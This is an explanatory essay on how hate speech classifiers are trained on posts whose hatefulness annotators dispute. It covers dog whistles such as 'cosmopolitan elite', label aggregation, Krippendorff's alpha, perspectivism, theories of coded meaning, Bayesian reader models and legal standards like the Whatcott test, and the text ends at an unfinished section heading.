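# Training classifiers and AI models on speech whose hatefulness readers dispute

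## How disputed speech is turned into training labels

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be hateful, usually from 0 to 1. Social media companies use classifiers because their users post far more than human moderators could read. Engineers build one by supervised learning, in which they collect thousands of posts, have people label each one, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. They then measure the model's accuracy on labelled posts kept out of training. The labels used for training and testing are both called "ground truth", which suggests that every post has a correct answer and that the labels record it.

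The suggestion does little harm for slurs and open threats. But informed readers disagree about whether some posts are hateful, often because the posts depend on a dog whistle, an expression with a hostile second meaning that only some readers know. Anyone who builds a classifier for such posts has to decide whose reading the model should learn. Companies that offer AI assistants face the same problem when a user asks whether a post is hateful.

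### From posts to a classifier

Developers first collect posts to label. Hate makes up a small part of what people write online, so most developers search for it. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 73 relied at least partly on keyword search. Others drew on pages or users that attract or produce a lot of abuse. Keyword search favours open hostility from the outset, since it finds only posts containing words that someone thought to look for.

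Annotators, who read and label the posts, then follow guidelines on what counts as hateful and which labels they may choose. Wang and colleagues found 34 datasets that use only yes-or-no labels and 54 that arrange their labels in a hierarchy, nearly always with a yes-or-no question at the top. For 23 datasets, the creators reported no definition of hate speech.

Usually, a few annotators then label each post. When the creators of a dataset split the work among a pool of annotators, each post most often gets two labels, and about five at most. If the labels differ, the creators have to combine them, a step known as aggregation. According to Wang and colleagues, the creators of 48 datasets took a majority vote, 27 teams brought in further annotators, eight held meetings, and nine threw away the disputed posts. The result is usually a hard label, which is a single class for each post.

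Engineers train the model on these hard labels. Whoever runs the model then picks a threshold, the score above which the platform removes a post or sends it to a moderator. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also more harmless ones.

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues gathered 4.7 million tweets from accounts of prominent US hate groups, kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology, and filtered out openly offensive material. Three crowd-workers, who had passed a short test on the definition of hate speech, labelled each tweet in the resulting sample as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, and all three agreed on 45.6%. The majority vote decided the label, so about half the tweets received a label that one of the workers had not chosen. When trained research assistants later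 sorted the 4,909 tweets labelled implicit hate into finer types, they dropped roughly 750 as not hateful.

### Explicit, implicit and coded speech

Explicit hateful speech attacks people directly, often with words that a keyword list would catch. Implicit hateful speech attacks them indirectly. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts the techniques into six types: irony, metaphor, pun, argot (a group's private vocabulary), abbreviation and idiom. Readers can understand much implicit hate from the text alone. ElSherief and colleagues give the example of a remark that it is no coincidence that the best places to live are majority white. The remark contains no slur, and readers can understand the insinuation without knowing any special vocabulary.

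In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) give an example of coded speech from 2019, when the US senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite" in a speech. They write that many listeners would hear a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people, while others hear an attack on Jews. The second reading has a history in the Soviet Union under Stalin. According to the "cosmopolitan elite" entry in the American Jewish Committee's glossary of antisemitic terms, the Soviet authorities accused Jews of being "rootless cosmopolitans" and had them arrested and tortured.

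Closer reading helps less with coded words than one might expect. A reader who doesn't know a word's hostile sense can reread the sentence many times without finding it. A reader who knows that sense also knows that many people still use the word in its ordinary sense, and the spelling doesn't show which is meant. Even two readers who agree that the coded meaning is present may disagree on whether the post is an attack. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) describes members of Congress using a term in its coded sense, one of them deliberately and another to draw attention to a policy she opposed. It adds that scholars disagree on how much intent a dog whistle requires.

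### One post, ten annotators

In an invented example, ten annotators read this post: "The cosmopolitan elite sold this town out, and they were never loyal to it anyway." They can label it "hateful" or "not hateful". Four choose "hateful" and six choose "not hateful".

Suppose four of ten annotators call a post hateful and six do not. A majority vote labels it "not hateful", the same label given to a post about the weather that all ten passed, and engineers will train the model to treat the two alike. The label doesn't record how close the vote was or which annotators were on each side. It also depends on which annotators were asked. If the developers had paid for only three labels, they could have drawn 120 different panels from the same ten people, and 40 of those panels, or one in three, would have labeled the post "hateful".

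Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that the standard training formula expects one right answer per example, but that a one-line change lets it use the share of annotators who chose each answer (a soft label) instead. She attributes the dominance of majority voting to annotation platforms that deliver a single label, a convention most projects have inherited. Some developers also feel they have no choice. Several of the researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) believed that items in their data were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for the next step in their work.

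### Why annotators disagree

Suppose we ask the ten annotators for their reasons. Three of the four who chose "hateful" know the antisemitic use of "cosmopolitan" and think the jibe about loyalty confirms it. The fourth chose the label by mistake. Of the six who chose "not hateful", two know the word only as a compliment. Two more know the antisemitic use but would want to see the writer's other posts before calling this one hateful. The last two notice the insinuation and dislike it, but reserve "hateful" for open abuse.

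That makes four sources of disagreement, and each turns up in real data.

- **The reader does not know the code.** Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cite research in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.
- **The post lacks context.** *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the case of a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostility. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the text may not tell.
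- **Readers place the line differently.** Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, quote a pandemic tweet, "2nd wave about to be a bitch". To some annotators the swear word is offensive wherever it appears, and to others it is just emphasis.
- **Someone slipped.** The same authors found a tweet about a singular voice and art across the world that an annotator had marked as offensive, for no reason anyone could see.

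Sandri and colleagues also tried to count how often each cause led to disagreement. They took 2,574 English tweets whose offensiveness five crowd-workers had disagreed about, and a linguist assigned each tweet a main cause. The annotators' own beliefs and sensibilities accounted for 66%, ambiguous wording such as sarcasm for 20%, and missing information for 14%. Carelessness accounted for 12 tweets, under 0.5%.

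The ranking of causes is probably more reliable than the figures. The linguist inferred the causes from the tweets, without asking the workers, and about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one. A second linguist repeated the exercise on 200 tweets and agreed only moderately with the first. The dataset's creators had already screened out careless workers. The scheme has no separate category for readers who did not know a code, so the figures don't show how common that is. Slips may also be more frequent than 12 in 2,574, because a slip on a borderline post looks the same as a judgement. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

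The cause of a disagreement determines the remedy. In the invented case, correcting the slip changes the vote from four against six to three against seven. Explaining the code to the two annotators who did not know it might then make the vote five against five, or change nothing. The other seven annotators knew the code and labelled with care, yet they still split three to four. Harvey and colleagues argue more generally that retraining annotators corrects errors but does not help when a post contains too little information to judge. They cite a study of annotation managers who took low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, though the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

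### Measuring agreement

Developers usually sum up agreement across a whole dataset in one figure. A raw percentage would mislead them. If nearly every post is harmless, two annotators who click "not hateful" without reading will agree nearly every time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that comes from the study of media content, allows for this by comparing the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

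alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items. Suppose the items are posts and the choice is again between "hateful" and "not hateful". Meg and Owen both label one post hateful and five not hateful. Of the remaining four, Meg alone labels one hateful and Owen alone labels three hateful.

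Meg and Owen differ on four of the ten posts, so observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty would differ. Six of the labels are "hateful" and fourteen are "not hateful", so that chance is 2 × (6/20) × (14/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the posts but score barely above chance, because with so many "not hateful" labels they would be expected to agree on about 56% by chance. Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

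A high alpha does not make the labels right. If the ten annotators of the cosmopolitan post were replaced with ten people who knew only the ordinary sense of the word, the new annotators would agree perfectly, the dataset's alpha would tend to rise, and the labels would no longer show the hostile reading. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement would give the same result, from validity, which is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. Agreement bears only on reliability. Most of the managers they interviewed still aimed for high agreement, partly because reviewers and other outsiders expect to see it.

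### From noise to perspectivism

For a long time researchers treated disagreement as noise around a true answer. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that assumes each item has one hidden correct label and uses the pattern of votes to estimate both that label and each annotator's error rate. Xu and Jurgens call the method foundational. It improves on majority vote when some annotators are careless, but it can fail badly on coded speech, because an annotator who regularly spots codes that the others miss looks statistically like one who makes many mistakes.

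Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) write in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that researchers have recognised for over twenty years that the single true answer is a convenient idealisation. Doubts about it grew as the field took on tasks such as detecting offence, where personal judgement plays a larger part. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reported that posts with low agreement still carry useful signal for training an offensive language classifier, and that annotators' labels on them are not random. This is evidence against discarding disputed posts or choosing their labels at random.

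In the same year, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named the alternative perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. It is the view that annotators' differing judgements are data to keep and model. In its weak form, developers gather many opinions but may settle on one label at the end. The strong form requires them to keep all the labels through training and testing. The simplest way to do so is to copy each post once per label, so the cosmopolitan post would enter the training set ten times, four times as "hateful" and six times as "not hateful". Basile and colleagues extend the case beyond matters of taste to hard medical images, where most raters can be wrong while the real experts are in the minority.

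The open competition series Learning With Disagreements changed in the same way. The first competition, in 2021, had one subjective task, on humour. The second, in 2023, dealt entirely with misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness, and 30 teams submitted predictions. The 2025 competition covered irony, sarcasm and two tasks on sentence meaning. It asked its 15 teams to predict the distribution of annotators' labels or, in a harder task, the label a particular annotator would choose.

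Dataset builders have been slower to change their practice, as the 48 majority votes in the survey by Wang and colleagues suggest. Strong perspectivism also has difficulty with coded speech. Sirotkina separates disagreement that better design can resolve from disagreement rooted in who the annotators are, which no redesign removes. The first kind can come from confusing categories or from annotators who lack competence on a question with a checkable answer. She recommends keeping every label for the second kind and warns that doing so for the first may present noise as perspective. She also concedes that many items contain both kinds, and the cosmopolitan post is an example. Two of the ten annotators did not know that "cosmopolitan" has an antisemitic use, which is a matter of fact. The seven informed annotators disagree about whether this post deserves the word "hateful", which is a judgement.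 A developer who keeps all ten labels preserves that disagreement, but also keeps the two uninformed labels and one made by a misplaced click.

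## How coded speech means different things to different readers

Seven of the ten annotators in the invented example knew that "cosmopolitan" has an antisemitic use, and at least two did not. Philosophers and linguists have offered several explanations of how a familiar phrase can convey a message to some readers that others miss. They disagree about whether the hostile meaning comes from the word itself, what the reader already believes, or what the speaker is trying to do. The answer matters for labelling because if the meaning belongs to the word, every post that uses the word carries it, whereas if readers infer it, the same word can be an attack in one post and harmless in another.

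### Overt and covert dog whistles

The term "dog whistle" comes from opinion polling. In 1988 Richard Morin of the *Washington Post* reported that small changes in wording could shift poll answers considerably. Researchers called this the "Dog Whistle Effect" because respondents heard something in the question that the researchers did not. The term later came to refer mainly to politicians who deliberately use wording in which some listeners hear something that others do not.

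In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) distinguishes overt dog whistles from covert ones. An overt dog whistle sends a message that the in-group knows it is receiving. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), she calls this an "overt code dogwhistle". Her main example is George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, where he spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard an ordinary flourish, but fundamentalist Christians would recognise a phrase they use for the power of Christ.

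Saul thinks those listeners could have taken Bush to be talking about Christ's power, or only to be showing that he speaks as they do. People who know a code well can still disagree about what someone has said in it. When Saul presented the example in the United States, some Christians thought the reading about Christ's power was exactly right, while others thought it would make the sentence heretical.

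A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul describes a 2005 experiment in which Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on antipoverty programmes or on new prisons for "violent criminals". A second group got the same question, but with "violent inner city criminals". In the first group, people's racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers. In the second, people who held negative stereotypes of black Americans were more likely to choose prisons, and people who rejected the stereotypes were less likely to.

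Saul argues that most white Americans want to think of themselves as fair and would reject an appeal they recognised as racist. The phrase leads them to apply attitudes they already hold to a question about prisons, but it works only while they are unaware of this effect. She compares this to deception, which also fails once the audience sees what the speaker is doing.

Annotators can report an overt code they know, but they can't report a covert effect on themselves, and those most swayed by a phrase are the least likely to label it hateful. Researchers detect covert effects by comparing groups of people, as Hurwitz and Peffley did. Covert effects may also be too widespread for labels to be of much use. In a 2002 study that Saul cites, an advertisement about "wasteful spending" strengthened the link between viewers' racial resentment and their choice of candidate, even when its pictures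 showed only things like medical files and the Statue of Liberty. Saul concludes that "government spending" is now a covert dog whistle. Even if she is right, a classifier that flagged every post about government spending would be useless.

### Whether the second meaning belongs to the word

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley treats a coded word's second meaning as something the word conventionally conveys. He argues that when news reports repeatedly pair "welfare" with images of black people in cities, the word comes to convey that black people are lazy. He calls this "not-at-issue" content, which a speaker takes for granted and does not put up for discussion. "John stopped smoking", for instance, takes for granted that John used to smoke, and a listener who answers "That's false" seems to deny only that he stopped. Stanley thinks that the not-at-issue content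 of "welfare" goes unchallenged in the same way every time someone uses the word, whatever else they say.

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, replies that code words "are not code for anything". He points out that speakers cannot take back background content of this kind. Someone who says that John stopped smoking, and then that he never smoked, contradicts herself. But a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner city families, most of whom are white, even though this may be false. So "inner city" does not conventionally convey that the people who live there are black.

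Khoo also rejects the simpler idea that "inner city" has two senses, as "funny" does. A strange man can be called funny without being humorous, but it is contradictory to call someone an "inner city pastor" if he was born, lives and works in the suburbs, even if he is poor and black.

In Khoo's own account the word has only its ordinary meaning, and the reader supplies the rest. Applied to the cosmopolitan post, it works like this:

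1. The post states that the cosmopolitan elite sold the town out.
2. The reader already believes that the cosmopolitan elite are Jews.
3. The reader infers, perhaps without noticing, that Jews sold the town out.

A reader who lacks the belief in step 2 never reaches step 3. Khoo adds that the belief can be about the term itself, for example that people who write "cosmopolitan elite" often mean Jews. This addition is needed to explain how the seven informed annotators recognised the code without believing anything bad about Jews.

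Khoo draws on an experiment that Ismail White published in 2007. White gave participants a news story in which a congressman defended food stamps as a safety net for families described, depending on the version, as "inner city", "African American", "poor" or "American". Among white participants, prejudice against black people became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most racially resentful participants were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least resentful. Naming African Americans explicitly had less effect. Khoo argues that "inner city", unlike "African American", gives a prejudiced reader a respectable reason for opposing the programme, such as a view about urban poverty.

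Saul has a different objection to Stanley. She imagines a black speaker telling a left-wing black audience that her mother was on welfare while earning the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. Nobody would take that sentence to suggest that black people are lazy. Stanley's view also fits the experiments poorly, since the added words shifted people's views in opposite directions depending on their racial attitudes.

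Khoo's account is weakest on substitution. If the effect of "inner city" comes from people's beliefs about inner cities, then "densely populated, high-crime urban areas" should have the same effect, and it may not. Khoo answers that people can hold a belief about a place under one description and not under another. Breitholtz and Cooper (2021) make a similar reply in *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction*, where they point out that someone can be glad that a glass is half full and sorry that it is half empty, though both descriptions fit the same glass. They also doubt that the effect is always tied to one wording. In an interview shown on *Last Week Tonight*, a shop worker recalled her manager telling her that her hair was "a little too urban" for the company's image. "Urban" there very probably meant "black", as "inner city" often does.

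For words like "welfare" and "inner city", Khoo's argument is stronger than Stanley's. But his tests depend on his own sense of what sounds contradictory, and he admits to assuming that White's participants would have heard the sentences as he does. Which account is right may also change as a word ages. Breitholtz and Cooper think that a hostile inference can gradually become part of a word's meaning, as happens when an ordinary word turns into a slur. In that case, Khoo would be describing an earlier stage and Stanley a late one, and a list of banned words would suit only the late stage.

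### What a phrase suggests about the speaker

Listeners also infer from word choice what sort of person is speaking. Linguists call the social identity a speaker projects this way a persona. *Towards functional, agent-based models of dogwhistle communication* (Henderson and McCready, 2020) uses the example of an answer about vaccines that Jill Stein, a US presidential candidate, gave on Reddit in 2016. She said it was a problem that agencies tied to "big pharma" tested and reviewed vaccines. Many readers would take this as a complaint about corporations. People familiar with anti-vaccine writing would also recognise one of its stock phrases, and might conclude that Stein shared its views. When critics accused her of dog-whistling, she could point to statements in which she had said that vaccines work.

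Henderson and McCready divide listeners into the in-group, a "savvy" out-group that knows the code without sharing the views, and a naive out-group that does not know the code. In their illustration, every listener initially thinks there is a 40% chance that Stein opposes both corporations and vaccines. After she says "big pharma", that rises to 60% for in-group and savvy listeners but only 42% for naive ones. In-group and savvy listeners draw the same conclusion, but only the in-group likes it. The phrase therefore helps a speaker whose audience is mostly naive, but is risky in front of a savvy one.

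In the Stein case, the phrase only signals what kind of person is speaking. Henderson and McCready distinguish such cases from dog whistles that also add to the meaning of the message, as when "inner city" means a black neighbourhood. With these, a listener first works out what kind of person is talking and then uses that to infer what they mean. "Cosmopolitan elite" may suggest that the writer is antisemitic, and it may also turn a complaint about the rich into one about Jews.

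Dénigot and Burnett (2020), in *Dogwhistles as Identity-based Interpretative Variation*, object to how an earlier version of this theory handles the second step. That version requires the listener to believe that inner city neighbourhoods are black, but informed people who don't believe this still recognise the coded meaning. In Dénigot and Burnett's model, listeners expect each persona to use words in particular ways, and interpret the phrase according to the persona they think they are hearing.

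Breitholtz and Cooper suggest a way to combine the persona account with Khoo's. They start from what rhetoricians call topoi, rules of thumb that take a listener from a remark to a conclusion. A politician who says "I love freedom, therefore I will lower taxes" relies on a topos that connects low taxes with freedom. Breitholtz and Cooper propose to link each persona to a set of topoi, and each topos to the inferences it allows, but they leave the details to future work. A reader who takes the writer of the cosmopolitan post for an antisemite could then interpret it using an antisemite's rule of thumb without accepting that rule.

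### Three readers and one phrase

The signalling model rests on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. For a reader who wonders whether a writer is bigoted, the rule is:

P(bigoted | phrase) = P(phrase | bigoted) × P(bigoted) ÷ P(phrase)

The left side is the probability that the writer is bigoted, given that the post contains the phrase. To find it, the reader needs to know how often bigoted writers use the phrase, how common such writers are, and how often the phrase appears overall.

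In an invented case, a phrase appears in 30% of posts by bigoted writers and 1% of posts by everyone else. Ruth knows these rates and thinks that 2% of writers are bigoted. Out of 10,000 posts, she expects 200 from bigoted writers, 60 of them with the phrase, and 9,800 from other people, 98 of them with it. She therefore puts the chance that a post with the phrase comes from a bigoted writer at 60 ÷ (60 + 98), or about 38%.

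Sam knows the same rates but thinks that 40% of writers are bigoted. He expects 1,200 posts with the phrase from bigots and 60 from others, so he puts the chance that a post with the phrase came from a bigot at about 95%. Tom agrees with Ruth that 2% of writers are bigoted, but he does not know the code. He assumes that everyone uses the phrase equally often, so his estimate stays at 2% when he sees it.

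| Reader | Before reading | After one coded phrase | After two coded phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, knows the code | 2% | 38% | 95% |
| Sam, knows the code | 40% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Tom, does not know the code | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Ruth, Sam and Tom all reason correctly from what they know, though Tom is missing a fact. Ruth may read a general social network and Sam may moderate a forum that attracts extremists, and each may be right about the writers they usually meet. If each of the three chooses "hateful" when they think the writer is more likely bigoted than not, Ruth and Tom outvote Sam, even though Ruth found the decision fairly close and Tom was unaware of any ambiguity.

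Telling Tom about the code would bring him to Ruth's 38%. Telling Ruth and Sam where the post appeared, or showing them more of the writer's posts, could bring their starting beliefs together. If a second phrase has the same rates as the first, and writers in each group use the two independently, Ruth moves to 95% and Sam to 99.8%. The two annotators of the cosmopolitan post who wanted to see the writer's other posts were asking for this kind of evidence.

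All these figures are about the writer. Even Sam's 95% doesn't settle whether the post is hateful, because a bigot can write a harmless post and someone with no ill will can repeat a hostile phrase.

### Whether a dog whistle needs intent

Some definitions of dog whistles require intent. The linguist Kimberly Witten, whom Saul quotes, defines a dog whistle as a speech act designed to allow two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message for part of the audience. Saul accepts this definition for overt, intentional dog whistles, but argues that people can also dog-whistle by accident.

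Saul's example is the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that no black person could be a citizen. George W. Bush made a point of opposing it, which puzzled many viewers, since almost everybody does. Opponents of abortion often cite it as a bad ruling that needed overturning, so they could take Bush to be promising to oppose abortion. Saul then imagines a left-wing opponent of Bush who does not know this and denounces *Dred Scott* too, for fear of seeming to tolerate slavery. Anti-abortion viewers wrongly take him for an ally.

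Khoo also thinks a phrase can work as a code without the speaker intending it. A politician who talks about inner cities may not know who lives there or what voters believe about them, and listeners will still draw the racial inference. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, gives a real example from some studies of coded language, where the assistants who question participants do not know what effect the researchers are looking for, and the wording still produces it. She explains this by the habits of a whole community. A phrase can work as a code when all competent speakers share one way of using it and some also have a second use that fits the same situations. Once both uses exist, anyone can invoke the second by accident.

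Breitholtz and Cooper leave open whether a dog whistle can be accidental. In their model, an exchange is a dog whistle if the speaker wants two audiences to draw different conclusions, and they accept that one might therefore deny that accidental dog whistles exist. One might instead count every accidental case as a dog whistle and hold the speaker responsible because he should have known better.

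Much of this disagreement is about how to use the term "dog whistle". No one involved denies that a careless speaker can prompt a hostile inference. Annotators can have trouble telling a deliberate code from an accidental one because the two can look identical in writing. Whoever designs the label has to decide separately whether it should depend on intent.

### Deniability and over-vigilant hearing

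In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular" and of generations of men not working. His colleague Barbara Lee called this a thinly veiled racial attack. Ryan answered that his remarks were about poverty, including rural poverty, and had nothing to do with race. Khoo cites the exchange as an example of deniability. Because "inner city" still has its ordinary meaning, Ryan could say he meant nothing more.

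Coded speech gives listeners deniability too. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argues that coded appeals let voters act on racial grounds while telling others, and even themselves, that they have different reasons. Breitholtz and Cooper note that a listener may privately draw a racist conclusion but refuse to agree with anyone who states it openly.

Deniability is also a good test of whether a hostile meaning has become part of a word. Dénigot and Burnett, drawing on Henderson and McCready, give the example of a speaker who calls Angela Merkel a "kraut" and is asked what he has against Germans. He cannot convincingly answer "nothing". But a speaker who says that Donald is on welfare can answer "nothing" when asked what he has against social programmes, and it may be true. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, groups dog whistles with other deniable devices, including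 generic stereotypes and "racial figleaves", which are remarks that provide cover for a racist statement. She connects this shared deniability with the growth of manipulative political speech.

In Ruth's calculation, bigots have cover because most posts containing the phrase are by people who are not bigoted. She expects the phrase in 158 posts, 98 of them by such people. A bigot who says he meant nothing by it is claiming that his post is one of the 98, and on this evidence alone Ruth would have to admit that it probably is.

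Because speakers can easily deny using a code, people who know the code may stop believing the denials. The savvy listener in Dénigot and Burnett's model assumes from the start that the speaker wants to please two audiences at once. In their worked example, that listener hears "inner cities" and assigns an 81% probability to the speaker wanting one audience to hear a racial message and the other not to. That is a sensible conclusion about a politician with a record of such talk, but the listener would reach the same figure about a town planner who meant nothing racial by the phrase, because the listener starts with the same assumption about every speaker.

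A reader can also be too suspicious of the phrase itself. Suppose it has become popular, and people who are not bigoted now use it in 10% of their posts instead of 1%. Ruth's figure should fall from 38% to about 6%, and Sam's from 95% to about 67%. If they learned the code years ago and never revised their estimates, they will keep overestimating the chance that someone who uses the phrase is a bigot. Annotators who know that a phrase can be coded, but not how often it is, will likewise label too many posts hateful. Dénigot and Burnett add that some speakers may use a dog whistle to provoke this reaction, so that they can complain of unfair attacks on their motives.

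### The life cycle of a dog whistle

*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (2024) describes how useful a dog whistle is to its speaker in terms of sensitivity and specificity, two measures also used in medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of the in-group that catches the second meaning, and specificity is the share of everyone else that misses it. The paper also follows the dog whistle through an idealised life cycle of rise and decline.

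In an invented audience of 1,000, 100 people belong to the in-group. When the code is new, 20 of them catch it, and so do 9 of the 900 outsiders. Sensitivity is 20% and specificity 99%, so the speaker is safe but reaches few supporters. Some years later, 80 of the in-group and 45 outsiders catch it. The phrase is probably most useful to the speaker at this stage. After journalists have explained it, 95 of the in-group and 630 outsiders catch it. Sensitivity has risen to 95%, but specificity has dropped to 30%, so the code now gives the speaker little protection.

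Breitholtz and Cooper score how well a speaker uses coded language with two listeners, an insider and an outsider. The speaker earns 1 if each hears only the message meant for him, but 0.5 if the outsider also realises what the insider is hearing. They admit that this measure is very simple, since being caught can be mildly embarrassing or can end a career.

As a code becomes widely known, people who mean no harm may stop using the phrase. If their rate of use in the invented case drops from 1% to 0.1%, Ruth's figure rises from 38% to about 86%. Denials become less believable, and the phrase moves closer to being a slur. The opposite can happen if ordinary users take up the phrase and outnumber those who use it as code. In either case, a label that was reasonable when an annotator gave it may be out of date by the time engineers train a model on it.

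Exposure can end a covert dog whistle much faster. The best-known case is from the 1988 US presidential election. William Horton, a black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, had escaped during a weekend release from prison, raped a woman and stabbed her partner. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate, had supported the release programme as the state's governor. An advertisement for his opponent, George H. W. Bush, told the story without mentioning race but showed Horton's photograph. The campaign called him "Willie", a nickname that, according to Khoo, not even his friends and family used.

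The advertisement ran only briefly and in a small area, but news programmes then replayed it repeatedly in reports about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls these replays "amplifier" dog whistles because many of the journalists greatly extended the advertisement's reach without wishing to stir up racial feeling. Dukakis had been well ahead in the polls, but his lead collapsed. In October the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. After the media took up the accusation, Dukakis began to recover, though he still lost.

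Polls change for many reasons, and Saul accepts that these prove little. Mendelberg's survey data from the campaign are stronger evidence. Racial resentment predicted support for Bush more closely among voters who had seen more of the advertisement, although resentment had not grown. The link began to weaken as soon as Jackson spoke. In Mendelberg's experiments, too, racial resentment predicted viewers' policy preferences after an advertisement that hinted at race, but not after one that mentioned it openly.

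Exposure worked because many voters did not want race to decide their vote. Saul is less confident that it would work today. When she first drafted her paper, she expected openly recognisable racial appeals to fail, but after Donald Trump's rise she was no longer sure. Exposure should also weaken an overt code less than a covert one, because the overt code's in-group already knows what it means and may not mind others knowing.

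In 1988 many commentators were sceptical of Jackson's charge and accused him of playing "the race card". If ten annotators had labelled the advertisement that October, most would probably have disagreed with him. Saul says Jackson's reading is now very widely accepted.

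## Deciding what the label should record

Someone labelling the Horton advertisement in 1988 could have asked what its makers meant by it, what a well-informed viewer would make of it, how black viewers took it, or how it affected the people who saw it. When developers ask only whether something is "hateful", each annotator decides alone which of these questions to answer, so two annotators can agree on every fact about a post and still label it differently.

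Suppose Frank, a retired machinist, wrote the cosmopolitan post. His factory closed when its owners moved the work abroad, and they are the people he means by "cosmopolitan elite". He picked up the phrase from a politician's speech and knows nothing about its history. He posts to a town group with 300 members. Two of them are Jewish, and both read the post as an attack on Jews. A third member, who hates Jews, reads it the same way and is delighted. The platform bans attacks on people for their religion, "including attacks in coded language".

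### What the writer meant

If the label "hateful" records the writer's intent, Frank's post is not hateful. If a committed antisemite wrote the same sentence, it would be a different act, and most people would blame only the antisemite. Intent also separates people who attack a group from people who quote the attack to condemn it. Researchers often include intent in their definitions. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that abusive language has a strong element of intention, which merely offensive language need not have.

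But annotators can't see intent, and speakers use dog whistles largely to hide it. If a label requires proof of hostile purpose, annotators will apply it to clumsy users of a code but not to the most careful ones. The Nexus Project's *A Campus Guide To Identifying Antisemitism In A Time Of Perplexity* (2024), written for universities during the Gaza war, treats intent as key but warns that no single objective tool can measure it.

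People often judge intent from indirect evidence, as criminal courts must. *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), a definition that more than 400 scholars have signed, lists some of this evidence: the pattern of a person's speech over time, and sometimes who the person is. To do more than guess at Frank's intent, an annotator would need his earlier posts, the conversation around this one, and anything he said when someone challenged him. Even then, most annotators would end up with a probability, as Ruth did with her 38%, and the developer would have to decide how high it must be for the label to apply.

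### What an informed observer would conclude

Courts have had to find a standard that does not depend on knowing what someone was thinking. In *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered four flyers attacking gay people that William Whatcott had handed out. The province's human rights code banned material that exposes people to hatred for reasons such as their sexual orientation. The court held that judges should ask whether a reasonable person, "aware of the context and circumstances", would see the material as exposing the group to hatred.

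The Centre for Constitutional Studies (2013) explains that judges must put aside their own opinions when they apply this test, and that "hatred" covers only extreme emotions, which the court called detestation and vilification. The media law blog Inforrm (2013) quotes a passage in which Justice Rothstein says the test does not depend on how intensely the author feels the emotion. Frank's good intentions would therefore not determine the outcome.

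The test suits coded speech because the imagined observer knows the context. The two annotators who had never met the antisemitic sense of "cosmopolitan" would qualify only after someone explained it to them. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) give a philosophical argument for a similar standard in *Subjective Isms?*. They say that offence depends on the individual, so an American is more likely than a European to be offended by the burning of a US flag. But they say racism and sexism rest on stereotypes that a whole culture shares and researchers can catalogue. There is therefore a true answer, for a given time and place, to whether a statement carries such a stereotype, even if it doesn't bother some readers.

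The reasonable person is hypothetical, so each judge or annotator has to imagine one, and may imagine someone much like themselves. In Whatcott's case, a tribunal and the first court found that the flyers broke the law, but the Court of Appeal found that they did not. The Supreme Court then revised the test and allowed the appeal only in part. Even observers who know the code can differ widely, as Ruth and Sam did.

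A defender of the test can reply that it is useful because it changes what counts as a reason, even though it was never going to produce unanimity. Under this standard, annotators have to give reasons that others can check, such as "most people who use this phrase today mean bankers," rather than "It didn't bother me." To check such claims, they would need a briefing on the expression's history, how often people now use it innocently, and where the post appeared.

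### How the targeted group reads it

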